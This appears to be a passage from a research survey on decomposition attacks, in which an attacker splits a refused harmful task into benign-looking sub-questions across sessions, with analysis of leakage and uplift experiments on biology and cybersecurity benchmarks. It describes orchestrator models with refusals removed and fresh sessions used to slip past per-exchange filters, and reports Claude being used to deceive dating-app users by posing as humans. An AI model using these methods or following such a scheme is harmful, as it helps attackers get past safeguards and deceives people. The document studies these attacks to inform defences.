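Distillation resembles decomposition in that the customer combines acceptable answers into something the provider forbids. But a decomposition attack fails if a particular piece is missing, whereas someone copying a model could lose any thousand of those 151 million exchanges with little effect on the copy. Distillation also involves no single harmful request for the model to refuse, since nobody can ask for a copy of its abilities in one message. And the violation lies partly in who is asking, because Anthropic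 does not sell access to Claude in China.

Anthropic identified the companies in the February campaigns mainly from IP addresses, account metadata and technical infrastructure, with some confirmation from other firms. In DeepSeek's case, the accounts also shared payment methods and sent traffic in coordinated bursts. Anthropic made these attributions itself, and it competes with the companies it accuses. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* noted that none of the three companies had responded publicly, and Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reported no immediate response from Alibaba. Google also warns that attackers can use legitimate access to try to clone a model.

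An exchange can hide harm even when no one combines answers. Anthropic found a studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised its service as fully human, while Claude played over 4,700 invented people who talked with at least 25,000 users in two weeks. The studio's instructions read like those of an ordinary role-play product, and Anthropic says the deception was not visible from inside any exchange. But every message deceived the person who received it, so the harm didn't depend on combining messages.

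### Why the cases give no rate

None of these sources gives the share of misuse that involves splitting. OpenAI reported on more than 40 networks of abusive accounts between February 2024 and October 2025, but it says only that "a meaningful share" of threat activity consists of requests that could be innocent or abusive depending on context, such as translating a text or modifying code. Anthropic says its September 2026 cases are the most notable and novel it has found and aren't typical. Brown and colleagues may be right that decomposition attacks are common, but they base this claim on examples.

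Published cases also overrepresent attacks that are easy to detect. If providers caught half of all clumsy attacks and one in a hundred careful ones, ten published cases of each would mean 20 clumsy attacks and 1,000 careful ones. Nobody knows the real detection rates, but the attackers in these cases gave themselves away by sending enormous numbers of requests, behaving like groups that investigators already knew, or leaving logs behind. Someone who asks a dozen ordinary questions from two unconnected accounts does none of this, so the lack of such cases in the reports is not evidence that they are rare.

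Investigators can also overcount decomposition attacks if, after identifying a criminal, they treat every harmless request in the account as part of an attack. Criminals use models for ordinary tasks too, such as translating emails and fixing bugs.

Providers also see only what happens on their own services. In *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, Schneier (2025) predicted that by the following year attackers would run models on their own computers, where providers could not see them. That has only partly happened. Talos found attackers using models without safeguards, but Anthropic's September 2026 cases include people who stole other customers' access keys to keep using Claude.

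A systematic review of a defined body of traffic would be a better basis for estimating how common these attacks are than a collection of striking cases. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts in biology. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some could also have served harmful ends. These figures describe the subjects of the research but don't show whether anyone had split a forbidden task to get help with it.

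## Measuring harm as information gained across answers

Documented cases give little idea of how much attackers gain by splitting up their questions, so researchers measure it in experiments. In one approach, Glukhov and colleagues score an attack by how much the replies raise the attacker's confidence in a forbidden answer. They call this increase impermissible information leakage, or leakage for short, and it can be measured across any number of replies together.

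Suppose a family is hiding from Anna which of four restaurants will host her birthday party, and nobody is allowed to name it. One cousin tells her that she can walk there, another mentions a garden, and an aunt says the place closes on Mondays. Only one of the four fits all three clues, so Anna learns where the party is without any relative breaking the rule.

A security adversary needs a forbidden output, so it would win only by getting a relative to name the restaurant. Formally, each request *q* has a set *T*ᵩ of forbidden outputs, and the attacker scores 1 if the response belongs to the set and 0 if it doesn't, so anyone can check the score by reading the response. Anna is an inferential adversary, who only needs to learn the answer. She begins with a probability for each possible answer and chooses *k* questions to raise the probability of the forbidden one. An inferential adversary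 can learn everything she needs from a model that never produces a forbidden output.

### A score for what the attacker learns

For a question with one forbidden answer, the definition is

leakage = *p*_after × log(*p*_after / *p*_before)

where the two probabilities are the attacker's confidence in that answer before and after the exchanges. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

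Glukhov and colleagues considered two simpler scores. Counting how many more questions the attacker gets right would miss changes in confidence that don't alter the attacker's first choice. Using only the logarithm of the ratio of final to initial confidence would treat a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 the same as a rise from 0.001 to 0.009, because both are ninefold, even though the second attacker still knows almost nothing. Multiplying the logarithm by the final confidence gives about 1.98 nats for the first rise and 0.02 for the second.

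Oddly, this weighting counts correcting a confident mistake for much more than giving the answer to an attacker who was merely unsure. An attacker who thinks four options are equally likely and becomes certain of the right one gains ln 4, or 1.39 nats. One who gave the right answer a 1% chance and becomes certain of it gains 4.61 nats, though both end up knowing the same thing.

Losing knowledge barely lowers the leakage score. If a misleading reply lowers the attacker's confidence in the right answer from 0.9 to 0.1, the leakage is only −0.22 nats. If confidence rises from 0.1 to 0.9 on one question and falls from 0.9 to 0.1 on another, the average leakage is 0.88 nats, yet the attacker still knows only one of the two answers. So a high average shows that the attacker learned some answers, but the attacker may also have lost others.

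Leakage differs from mutual information, the standard measure of how much one thing reveals about another, because mutual information counts changes in belief about every possible answer. Suppose the relatives convince Anna that the party is at a restaurant where it isn't. Her uncertainty disappears and the full sum over all four restaurants is 1.39 nats, but the leakage is zero, since she is no closer to the forbidden answer. Glukhov and colleagues chose the narrower measure because a provider need not worry about an attacker who becomes sure of something harmless or false.

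*Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) uses ordinary mutual information to estimate how many queries an attacker needs to make a jailbreak work or reconstruct a hidden text. If each query reveals *I* bits about the target, an attacker who accepts a failure rate of *ε* needs at least log₂(1/*ε*)/*I* queries. At a tenth of a bit per query and a 1% failure rate, that is 67 queries. In the paper's tests, attackers who saw only the model's answers needed about a thousand queries, while those who also saw its reasoning needed a few dozen. This comparison helps a provider decide whether to hide the reasoning. The method can't measure decomposition, because it counts a jailbreak as successful only when a classifier flags the response as harmful.

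### Small attackers and a filtered target

Glukhov and colleagues tested their measure on WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) describes it as 3,668 four-option questions written by experts, with 1,273 on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cybersecurity. The format suits the formula because a language model assigns a probability to each option, and the researchers can read those probabilities directly before and after the attack.

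The attacker, a small model, read a question, wrote three sub-questions and sent each one to a larger target model in a fresh conversation. Filters screened the sub-questions and the replies, and if either was flagged, the attacker got no reply to that sub-question. The attacker kept the relevant part of each reply, wrote up to three more sub-questions based on what it had learned, and then answered the original question. The baseline was PAIR, a jailbreak in which one model keeps rewriting a prompt and a judge model scores the responses. PAIR had the same limit of six exchanges, and its attacker also answered the question at the end, so the same formula could be used to score both attacks.

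The October 2024 version used Llama-3.1-70B as the target and only 35 biology and 64 chemistry questions, all of which the open safety classifier Llama Guard had flagged as unsafe. The mean leakage was as follows.

| Attacker model | Subject | Decomposition | PAIR | *p*-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Biology | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.034 |
| Mistral-7B | Chemistry | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.317 |
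| Llama-3.1-8B | Biology | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.0055 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chemistry | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.0004 |

Decomposition leaked more information in all four comparisons, although chance could easily explain the difference for Mistral-7B in chemistry. An attacker whose confidence rises from 25% to about 81% gains 0.95 nats. But a few corrected mistakes could also produce that average, which had a standard error of 0.22.

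The filters also flagged decomposition attacks less often than PAIR. With Mistral-7B, they flagged an average of 0.34 exchanges per decomposition attack in biology, against 1.15 for PAIR, and 0.30 against 2.07 in chemistry. Glukhov and colleagues suspect that PAIR did worse because disguising a forbidden question well enough to pass the filters conflicts with getting a clear answer to it, whereas a decomposition attack can gain a little information from every reply.

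The final version, published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, uses 126 biology, 283 chemistry and 335 cybersecurity questions, with four targets and three attackers. Decomposition again extracted more information than PAIR on average. One target was a copy of Llama that the researchers had put through unlearning, which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge. Unlearning lowered its score on the WMDP biology questions from 82% to 44% and its score on a general knowledge test from 82% to 76%. Decomposition still worked against it, perhaps because the model could still provide the ordinary facts from which an attacker could work out the answer.

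In one biology example, the attacker's confidence in the right answer rose from 10% to 98.5%, a leakage of about 2.25 nats. PAIR reached 80% on the same question with a request and a response that both looked safe. An attack designed to force out forbidden text can therefore leak information without producing any such text. Both attackers were trying to learn the same answer, so the experiment compares two ways of asking questions more than two kinds of adversary.

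The failures also affect what the averages mean. Some sub-questions left out necessary context, for example by asking about a computer program without including it. Others only reworded the original question, which happened more often in chemistry, where many questions ask for a single fact that can't be split into parts. If the filters let a reworded question through, all the leakage comes from one exchange. This raises the average leakage even though it isn't decomposition in the strict sense.

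These results are dated. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores of about 86% in biology for two open-weight models, and 77% and 73% in chemistry, with almost no refusals. An attacker who already gives the right answer an 86% probability can gain at most 0.15 nats from any source, so repeating the experiment with such an attacker would show low leakage however good the decomposition was.

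### Putting a limit on *k* answers

Measuring leakage across several answers together also makes it possible to guarantee a limit on it. Glukhov and colleagues propose that a provider limit the expected leakage, averaged over all the replies the system might give. The limit *ε* must hold for any *k* questions from any attacker in a specified set. They call a system that meets this condition an information censorship mechanism.

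Nobody could check every possible set of *k* questions. Their composition theorem instead starts from a limit on one answer. If no single answer has an expected leakage above *ε*, then

expected leakage from *k* answers ≤ *kε* + dependence

where the last term measures how much the replies reveal about one another once the forbidden answer is fixed.

A small example shows why the theorem needs the dependence term. Suppose the secret is one digit of a safe's code. One permitted answer is a random digit, and another is the last digit of the sum of the secret and that random digit. Each answer alone is equally likely to be any digit from 0 to 9, whatever the secret is, so each leaks nothing and *kε* is zero. Together they reveal the secret, so the leakage is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, and all of it comes from the dependence term.

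The dependence term is zero if the forbidden answer alone determines every reply. Total leakage is then at most the sum of the limits on each answer, so 20 answers limited to 0.05 nats each leak at most 1 nat. Glukhov and colleagues suggest that this condition could hold when the model has a single true answer and all its replies follow from it. It doesn't hold in the payroll example, because the two totals depend on nine other salaries as well as the secret one. A decomposition attack relies on pieces that are much more useful together than separately. Dependence can be large in that case, and the theorem sets no upper limit on it. The theorem also assumes the *k* questions are fixed in advance, while the attacker in the experiment wrote its second set after reading the first replies.

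### The price of withholding answers at random

Glukhov and colleagues describe one mechanism that would meet the limit for a single answer. The system lets the model's reply through with probability *t* and otherwise returns something safe, such as an empty message. The right setting is

*t* = *ε* / (largest expected leakage from any single answer)

or 1 if that fraction is larger than 1. If one answer can leak 1 nat and the limit is 0.05, only 5% of answers get through. Assuming that an empty message is worth nothing to an honest user, the service loses 95% of its value wherever the provider uses the mechanism.

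The formula uses the worst answer to any question, so as written it would withhold 95% of replies on every topic, including bread recipes. A provider could apply the mechanism only to sensitive questions, but it would first need to know which questions can't leak more than the limit. That requires recognising harmless-looking questions that leak, which is the original problem.

Users can also repeat a question, and someone who asks it 20 times has a 64% chance of getting the reply at least once. This is consistent with the theorem, which allows 1 nat over 20 exchanges, but the limit protects little unless the provider can also restrict how often each person asks. To keep the total over 20 exchanges at 0.05 nats, even without any dependence, the provider would have to let through only one answer in 400.

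An average limit also permits rare large leaks, because when the mechanism releases an answer, it releases all of it. If a thousand attackers each ask once, about 50 of them get the full answer. A low average is therefore not very reassuring when one person could use the knowledge to do great damage.

### What carries over from differential privacy

The model for this guarantee is differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork proposed in 2006. Data publishers had tried to protect people by deleting their names, but researchers identified them by combining the remaining details with other sources. Differential privacy adds random noise to published statistics so that any result would be almost as likely without any one person's record. Its parameter, also written *ε*, caps the change in likelihood at a factor of e^*ε*. Glukhov and colleagues compare filters on single responses to deleting names,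 and hope that AI safety will likewise move to limiting total leakage.

Differential privacy adds up leakage across answers in a similar way. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular person is in a database. One answer with *ε* = 0.05 can't raise that above about 51%. Twenty such answers have a combined *ε* of at most 1, which could raise it to about 73%. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) converts *ε* into beliefs in this way and examines how it grows over many answers at 0.05 each. Its bounds hold for any starting belief, whereas Glukhov and colleagues' guarantee covers only attackers whose starting beliefs the provider has included.

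A larger difference is in what the user wants. A researcher studying a hospital's records usually wants a fact about thousands of patients, and noise that hides one patient barely affects it. Someone asking how two chemicals react wants that particular fact, which an attacker may also want, and noise in the answer can't be averaged out over other facts.

Glukhov and colleagues' utility theorem puts this in general form. Under any mechanism that meets the limit, what an honest user can learn from a reply is at most

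*ε* + (what remains unknown about the user's question once the forbidden answer is known) + (what the reply teaches an attacker about permissible answers)

The cap is the smallest value of this total across all forbidden questions and attackers. Instructions for making a weapon contain no information about baking bread, so the middle term is large for a baker and the cap makes no practical difference. The middle term is zero for a toxicologist whose question is the forbidden one. Apart from information that would also steer an attacker towards permissible answers, the toxicologist can learn no more than *ε*, the same tiny amount as the attacker. Better filtering can't avoid this while the provider treats the toxicologist and the attacker alike. The theorem gives only an upper limit and doesn't guarantee the baker a useful answer, and random withholding at the 5% setting would fail both the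 baker and the toxicologist.

### What the provider would have to know

The guarantee needs a list of forbidden questions and answers, which a database owner has and a language model provider usually lacks. Two papers from 2026 show that this kind of reasoning can work for language models when someone can specify the secret. *Answer-Only Disclosure* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about private documents and counts every answer against an information budget for each document, measured in nats. A random six-digit code contains 13.8 nats, and a budget of 4 limits the chance of guessing it to at most 34%. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) sets up a game in which an adversary asks a model *k* questions and tries to infer a yes-or-no fact about a secret from the model's benign replies.

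Nobody can specify exactly which dangerous knowledge should be forbidden, so Glukhov and colleagues let classifiers decide in their experiment. The result depended heavily on which classifiers they used. Llama Guard alone flagged 35 biology questions and 64 chemistry questions. Adding a second classifier, ShieldGemma, raised the totals to 126 biology questions and 283 chemistry questions, more than two thirds of all the chemistry questions in WMDP. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that experts in the field hadn't considered the questions explicitly dangerous.

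Brown and colleagues object that an attacker wouldn't need decomposition to get these answers, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the WMDP questions without refusing. The format may explain part of this, since *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* presents evidence that a model refuses less when it has to reply with a single letter. But Brown and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions to be more harmful, then automatically filtered the results for difficulty and for refusal by safety-trained models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused over 90% of the multiple-choice questions that remained, so the format can't be the whole explanation. The objection is a good one, because the first strict condition for decomposition is that the model refuses the whole task, and two of the leading models of the time almost never refused.

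Decomposition answered 45% of Brown and colleagues' questions correctly with GPT-5 as the target, compared with 13% for PAIR. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the target, PAIR did better, answering 63% correctly compared with 53% for decomposition. Decomposition's advantage seems to be greatest where the target refuses most.

The provider also has to know what attackers believe before they start. An attacker who gives the right answer a one-in-a-million chance and then becomes certain gains 13.8 nats. Including this attacker among the possible ones cuts the share of answers that can get through from 5% to under 0.4%, and including a more ignorant one would cut it further. Ignorance has no natural limit, so the guarantee depends on a decision about how ignorant an attacker can be.

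How little an attacker knows at the start is a poor guide to danger. A skilled chemist who goes from 60% to 99% sure of one remaining step gains only 0.5 nats of leaked information, but may now be able to finish the job. A beginner can gain ten times as much and still have no idea what to do with it. The proofs also assume that an attacker's beliefs before and after are consistent with each other under the laws of probability, and a small language model's stated probabilities often won't be.

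Multiple-choice answers make beliefs easy to measure but also introduce problems. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that three models all answered 405 of the WMDP biology questions (almost 32%) correctly when they saw the options without the question. The options also give the attacker a list of candidates, which a real attacker would have to think of first. In the biology example above, the attacker asked about three of the four options, one at a time.

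Even when a model really knows the answers, its score may be a poor measure of ability. Brown and colleagues found that, across ten models, WMDP biology scores had a correlation of only 0.11 with a broader measure of biology ability, compared with 0.94 for their own questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cautions that a score on the chemistry questions doesn't show whether a model can use its knowledge in a task with several steps. Leakage on WMDP is best read as evidence that permitted answers can together reveal a withheld fact, not as a measure of how much closer anyone came to a weapon.

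### Scoring the combined answer instead

Later work still judges the answers together but has moved away from measuring the attacker's beliefs. Sun and colleagues credit Glukhov and colleagues with formalising leakage through combined answers, but their own definition counts the operations an attacker has obtained.

*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the risk as the probability that the combined output falls in a forbidden set. This uses the same yes-or-no test as the security adversary, but applies it to what the attacker assembles, which the provider may never see. The definition doesn't require starting beliefs, but it does require specifying what is forbidden.

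They also prove a link between this risk and a model's general quality. Let *R* be the risk with the actual model, and *R*\* the risk with an ideal model that has learned the patterns in its training data perfectly. For *k* questions,

|*R* − *R*\*| ≤ √(*kΔ*/2)

where *Δ* is the model's excess loss, a measure of how far its answers to permitted questions fall short of the ideal. With five questions and an excess loss of 0.01 nats per answer, the two risks differ by at most 0.16. So if the training data already contain the scattered pieces of something dangerous, improving the model on ordinary questions brings its risk closer to the ideal model's.

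The bound is too loose to predict much about real models, because the loss is summed over every token in an answer. An excess loss of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 2 nats over a 200-token answer, and five such answers give a bound of about 2.2. That bound is uninformative, because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

Their experiment provides more direct evidence. A model with its refusals removed split each of 600 harmful goals into five neutral-sounding questions, then combined the target model's answers. Only the target model varied. Four language models judged which combined answers would be more useful for the harmful goal. Within the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, larger target models tended to produce more useful answers.

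Complete refusals made a model less useful to the attacker. DeepSeek's model refused 11% of the questions outright and was comparatively unhelpful to the attacker. GPT-5.2 refused fewer than 2% outright and partly refused another 19%, but its answers remained competitive because a partial refusal can still contain information worth combining. Liao and colleagues caution that some of the judges often disagreed and that experts would need to check the results before anyone treated them as a measure of real danger.

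## Measuring harm as a task the attacker could not otherwise complete

Liao and colleagues could rank target models by how useful their answers were, but every attack they compared had help from some target model. Their results can't show how far the attacker would have got with no help at all. Measuring uplift requires that missing figure. Uplift is the rise in completed harmful tasks when the attacker adds the target model's answers to what they already have:

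uplift = (success rate with the target model) − (success rate without it)

Uplift is the attack success rate minus the share of tasks the attacker would have completed alone. Suppose two attackers each complete 60% of their tasks with a target model's help, but one would have completed 58% alone and the other 5%. Their attack success rates are the same, but the uplift is 2 percentage points for the first and 55 for the second.

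Some popular benchmarks leave little room to show uplift. Brown and colleagues gave open models the chemical, biological and cybercrime tasks from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, along with a simple jailbreak. Most models scored above 80%, so a stronger model could add little. *Magnet* (2026) compares attack success rates when the attacker delivers a task in one turn, over several turns or across sessions. Splitting the task across sessions raised the rate for many models but made no meaningful difference for others. This comparison shows whether splitting gets past a model's refusals, but not whether the attacker needed that model.

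### Hard parts and malicious parts

Jones and colleagues designed an attack in which a strong model does the hard but benign part of a task and a weak model does the easy but malicious part. This attack only makes sense if the attacker has limited abilities. An attacker who can already produce the harmful output could "misuse" any model by asking it to copy that output.

One experiment aimed to produce programs that did a stated job but contained a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus wrote 100 programming questions with three possible flaws each, for a total of 300 tasks. A strong model did the ordinary programming from prompts that didn't mention a flaw, and a weak model then made the malicious change. GPT-4 judged whether each program worked and had the flaw.

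Jones and colleagues also had each model try the task alone, both in a single prompt and by playing both roles in the two-step procedure. Playing both roles shows whether the gain comes from combining two models or from working in two steps. The table uses the better of each weak model's two solo results. Claude 3 Opus scored zero on both.

| Weak model | Alone | With Claude 3 Opus | Uplift in points |
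|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 10.0% | 10.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 4.0% | 4.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.3% | 42.7% | 39.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 49.7% | 25.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 31.3% | 6.0 |

The uplift was largest with Llama 2 70B, where the combination completed 42.7% of the tasks and neither model alone completed more than 3.3%. Mistral 7B reached a higher success rate in combination but had less uplift, because it could already do a quarter of the tasks alone. Mixtral's gain was small enough to be due to chance.

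These models are now old, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the questions were synthetic and that security professionals would have been better judges than GPT-4, but too expensive for 12,000 outputs. Brown and colleagues again object that strong models would comply, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o don't refuse the example tasks from the paper's malicious-script experiment. This objection is weaker for the experiment on flawed programs, where all the Claude 3 models nearly always refused.

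### Fifty questions in biology

Brown and colleagues built their question set, Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, to leave room for uplift. Each question had to meet three criteria:

1. A weak model can't answer it.
2. Strong, safety-trained models refuse it.
3. A strong model without safeguards can answer it.

If the first criterion fails, the attacker needs no help. If the second fails, the attacker has no reason to split the question. If the third fails, the target model cannot contribute anything.

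Few questions met all three. Brown and colleagues started with 4,800 of GPT-4.1's rewritten biology questions. Three strong models agreed on the answer to 4,042 of them, and Claude models refused 1,227 of those. Removing the questions that weak models could answer left 50. The paper's appendix describes three rounds of generation totaling 7,500 candidates, so the starting number is uncertain, but about 1% remained either way. An answer counts as correct if it matches the one the three strong models agreed on, since no expert wrote an answer key.

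In the decomposition attack, the orchestrator was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that wrote the sub-questions and combined the replies. Every attack could make up to twelve calls to the target model per question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. "Best jailbreak" is the highest score among four jailbreaks, including Crescendo.

| Target model | Asked directly | Crescendo | Best jailbreak | Decomposition | Decomposition with a trained splitter |
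|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 13.0 | 18.7 | 45.3 | 50.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 20.7 | 46.7 | 41.6 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 52.7 | 67.3 | 52.8 | 65.6 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 53.3 | 56.7 | 52.0 | 68.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 65.3 | 70.7 | 68.4 | 74.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 86.0 | 88.7 | 79.3 | 82.0 |
| o3-mini | 77.7 | 86.1 | 86.1 | 82.0 | 81.2 |

Basic decomposition outperformed the best jailbreak only against GPT-5. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best jailbreak scored more than 14 points higher. Picking the best of four jailbreaks after seeing the scores is a little unfair to decomposition, but individual jailbreaks also outperformed it on several of the models.

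Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused direct questions almost as consistently as GPT-5, but a jailbreak still reached 46.7% on it, while jailbreaks mostly failed on GPT-5. The advantage of decomposition therefore seems to depend more on how well a model resists jailbreaks than on how often it refuses direct questions. Decomposition may become more attractive to attackers as providers get better at stopping jailbreaks.

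For the last column, Brown and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to split questions better, using only harmless examples. The training raised the score against o3 by nearly 17 points but didn't make Qwen noticeably better at answering the questions without a strong model, so the improvement came from getting more useful answers out of the target.

GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the sub-questions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only 42.0%. Either the models refused harmless questions, or many of the sub-questions weren't harmless, in which case some of these attacks were not decomposition in the strict sense.

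### What guessing would have scored

With four options per question, random guessing scores about 25%. GPT-5's direct score of 1.3% is far lower because a refusal counts as a wrong answer. The rise from 1.3% to 45.3% therefore overstates the uplift, since an attacker whom GPT-5 refuses can still guess. An attacker who used Crescendo against GPT-5 would have scored higher by guessing at random.

The uplift from GPT-5 is about 20 points when measured against guessing. In a stricter baseline, Qwen writes the sub-questions, answers them itself and combines the answers. Qwen scored between 27.6% and 33.2% this way, depending on the number of sub-questions, so the uplift over this baseline is 12 to 18 points. That is still substantial, but much less than the 44-point gap between GPT-5's direct score and its score under decomposition.

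The way Brown and colleagues selected questions could also inflate uplift. They kept a question if the weak models answered it incorrectly in at least four of five runs. A model guessing at random among four options would do that badly on about 63% of questions, but would score 25% on average if it guessed again on those questions. Comparing the decomposition score with the weak models' scores in the filtering runs would count this chance improvement as uplift. Using fresh runs of the weak model as the baseline, such as Qwen's solo runs, avoids the problem.

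Fifty questions is also a small sample. A score of 45.3% means about 23 correct answers. Brown and colleagues report an error of ±2.5 points, but the standard error when generalizing to other questions of the same kind could be as high as 7 points. The uplift from GPT-5 is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

The gain from decomposition on refused questions seems to come from getting answers that the target model would otherwise refuse to give. Brown and colleagues ruled out the explanation that splitting a question helps by giving the models more time to think, because decomposition did worse than asking directly on ordinary WMDP questions, which the target answers without refusing. They also made 15 cybersecurity questions, on which uplift was smaller, partly because the models refused fewer of them.

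### Removing everything except the target model

A real attacker has to complete a task, which multiple-choice questions don't test. *Divide, Consult, Conquer* (Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measured uplift on complete cybersecurity tasks. The orchestrators were four open models that run on the attacker's own computers, all with their refusals removed, and the targets were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The orchestrator worked on the task itself and asked the target for help when it got stuck. Each request went to a new session that contained nothing from earlier ones.

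A small model needs a lot of supporting software, called a harness, to do this work. The harness keeps notes, runs commands and helps the model recover from mistakes. If only the attacker with access to a target model had a harness, the harness's benefits would look like uplift from the target. Russinovich and colleagues avoided this by comparing four settings.

| Setting | What it tests |
|---|---|
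| Target model gets the whole task | Whether the target is able to do it |
| Target model gets the whole task and a stricter policy | Whether the target refuses it under that policy |
| Orchestrator works alone with the harness | Whether the attacker needs the target |
| Orchestrator has the same harness and can consult the target | Whether the target's answers make the difference |

A task was a candidate for uplift if the target could solve it, the target refused it under the stricter policy, and the orchestrator failed it in three attempts on its own. The orchestrator then got up to three more attempts at each candidate, in which it could consult the target. The researchers used 43 tasks from CyBench, a set of security competition puzzles, and 43 from BountyBench, which uses flaws in real software. Both benchmarks check solutions automatically, so no judge has to decide whether an attempt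 succeeded. The table shows how many candidates each orchestrator solved.

| Orchestrator | CyBench, GPT-5.5 | CyBench, Opus 4.8 | BountyBench, GPT-5.5 | BountyBench, Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 8 of 14 | 7 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 2 of 3 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 2 of 21 | 4 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 1 of 8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 of 16 | 4 of 11 | 0 of 9 | 1 of 4 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 6 of 21 | 6 of 15 | 0 of 22 | 0 of 13 |

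The percentages here measure something different from those of Brown and colleagues. Solving 8 of 14 candidate tasks closes 57% of the gap between Gemma-4-31B and GPT-5.5, which is the share of the withheld ability that the attacker recovered. The increase in what the attacker could do overall is at most 19 percentage points, measured across all 43 CyBench tasks.

These results are seriously limited as evidence about the models as people actually use them. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 solved the candidate tasks when asked directly, with their providers' usual safeguards in place, so a real attacker could have skipped the decomposition and asked for the whole task. The models refused only under the stricter policy, which the researchers added as an instruction in the prompt. The experiment shows what might happen if a provider adopted that policy and enforced it in this way.

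Russinovich and colleagues consider the added policy a conservative choice because consultation had to work despite it. This holds for the separate requests, but the policy also caused the refusals that made splitting useful. Under the policy, the target was supposed to assess help cumulatively over the whole conversation, but each request arrived in a new conversation, so there was no earlier help to count.

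Selection could matter here too. An orchestrator that can solve a particular task one time in five has a 51% chance of failing three attempts in a row, which would make the task a candidate. It then has a 49% chance of succeeding at least once in three more attempts, even without consultation. Giving the orchestrator another three solo attempts at each candidate would show how many of the recovered tasks were luck. Luck is unlikely to explain everything, since Gemma-4-31B solved five of the CyBench candidates with both target models, but consultation could have closed less than 57% of the gap.

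### The biology scores

Russinovich and colleagues had to use a weaker design for biology because providers blocked so many direct requests that the researchers couldn't establish what the target models could do. Instead, an expert wrote 100-point marking schemes for eight steps of a hypothetical attack, and Grok-4.3 marked each system's text. Gemma-4-31B averaged 62.3 alone, 75.3 with the harness and 83.1 with consultation.

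Consultation added only 7.8 points of the rise from 62.3 to 83.1, although the paper's abstract attributes the whole rise to it. The other 13.0 points came from the harness, which in this experiment also gave the orchestrator information about the marking scheme.

Grok-4.3 was both the judge and one of the two target models, so it might have favoured its own answers. Any such bias seems to have had little effect, because consulting GPT-5.5 led to the same average of 83.1. GPT-5.5 scored about zero when asked directly, far below the small open model working alone.

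Consultation helped most on steps that overlap with ordinary research, adding about 15 points on one of them. It made almost no difference on another step, where the requests more clearly revealed a harmful purpose. It also tended to add less on steps where GPT-5.5's input classifiers blocked more requests. Checks on single exchanges seem to limit this kind of attack when the individual requests look dangerous.

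The 7.8 points are hard to interpret because, unlike a cybersecurity task, which has a clear point of completion, this scale has no score at which an attack would work. A better-written plan could score higher without being more likely to succeed, and the researchers did no laboratory work that could have shown whether this happened.

### Whether a better orchestrator gains more

A capable orchestrator needs less help but can also make better use of it. Uplift depends on both:

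uplift = (share of tasks the target can do and the orchestrator can't) × (share of those that consultation recovers)

With GPT-5.5 on CyBench, Gemma-4-12B had 21 tasks left to gain and recovered 2 of them, while Gemma-4-31B had 14 left and recovered 8. The better orchestrator therefore had four times the uplift, despite having less room to improve.

Brown and colleagues' results with stronger open models show the opposite pattern. GPT-5's help raised Qwen2.5-72B's score on the biology questions from 68% to 78%, but left Qwen3-235B's at 73%. Gemini 2.5, which is more willing to answer, raised Qwen3-235B's score by 12 points. Qwen3-235B's solo score may be inflated, because a Qwen3 model was one of the three whose agreement set the answer key.

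Together these results suggest that uplift rises and then falls as orchestrators improve, because very weak ones can't use the answers and very strong ones can complete the task without them. This is a reasonable guess, but the evidence for the rise and the fall comes from different tasks, and no single experiment has confirmed the whole pattern.

A model's ability to use help is also partly separate from its ability to solve tasks alone. Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-27B each solved 14 BountyBench tasks alone, but with GPT-5.5's help, Gemma solved three more and Qwen solved no more. Russinovich and colleagues compared the logs of Gemma-4-31B and Muse-Glimmer-30B on one task that only Gemma solved. Gemma queried the target three times, tested each answer and moved on to the next problem. With Opus 4.8 as the target, Muse queried it 18, 21 and 27 times in its three failed attempts. Muse kept sending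 queries about files that only it could open and about facts it had already been given.

An attacker can be dangerous even when uplift is low. Qwen2.5-72B alone scored 68% on the dangerous questions, while Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-5's help scored 45.3%. An attacker who can run the larger model gets little from GPT-5, so even a perfect defence around GPT-5 would make little difference to what that attacker can do.

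### The attacker's next best option

A fair baseline is what the attacker would do without the target model's help. Refusals can make a measured baseline too low. Llama 3.1 405B seemed to gain 37 points from GPT-5, but it started at only 34%, partly because it refused some of the questions. A determined attacker would remove those refusals first. Even without refusals, a weak model may not be capable enough. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a weaker model that never refused still failed the complete tasks, and a stronger model with its safeguards in place did better.

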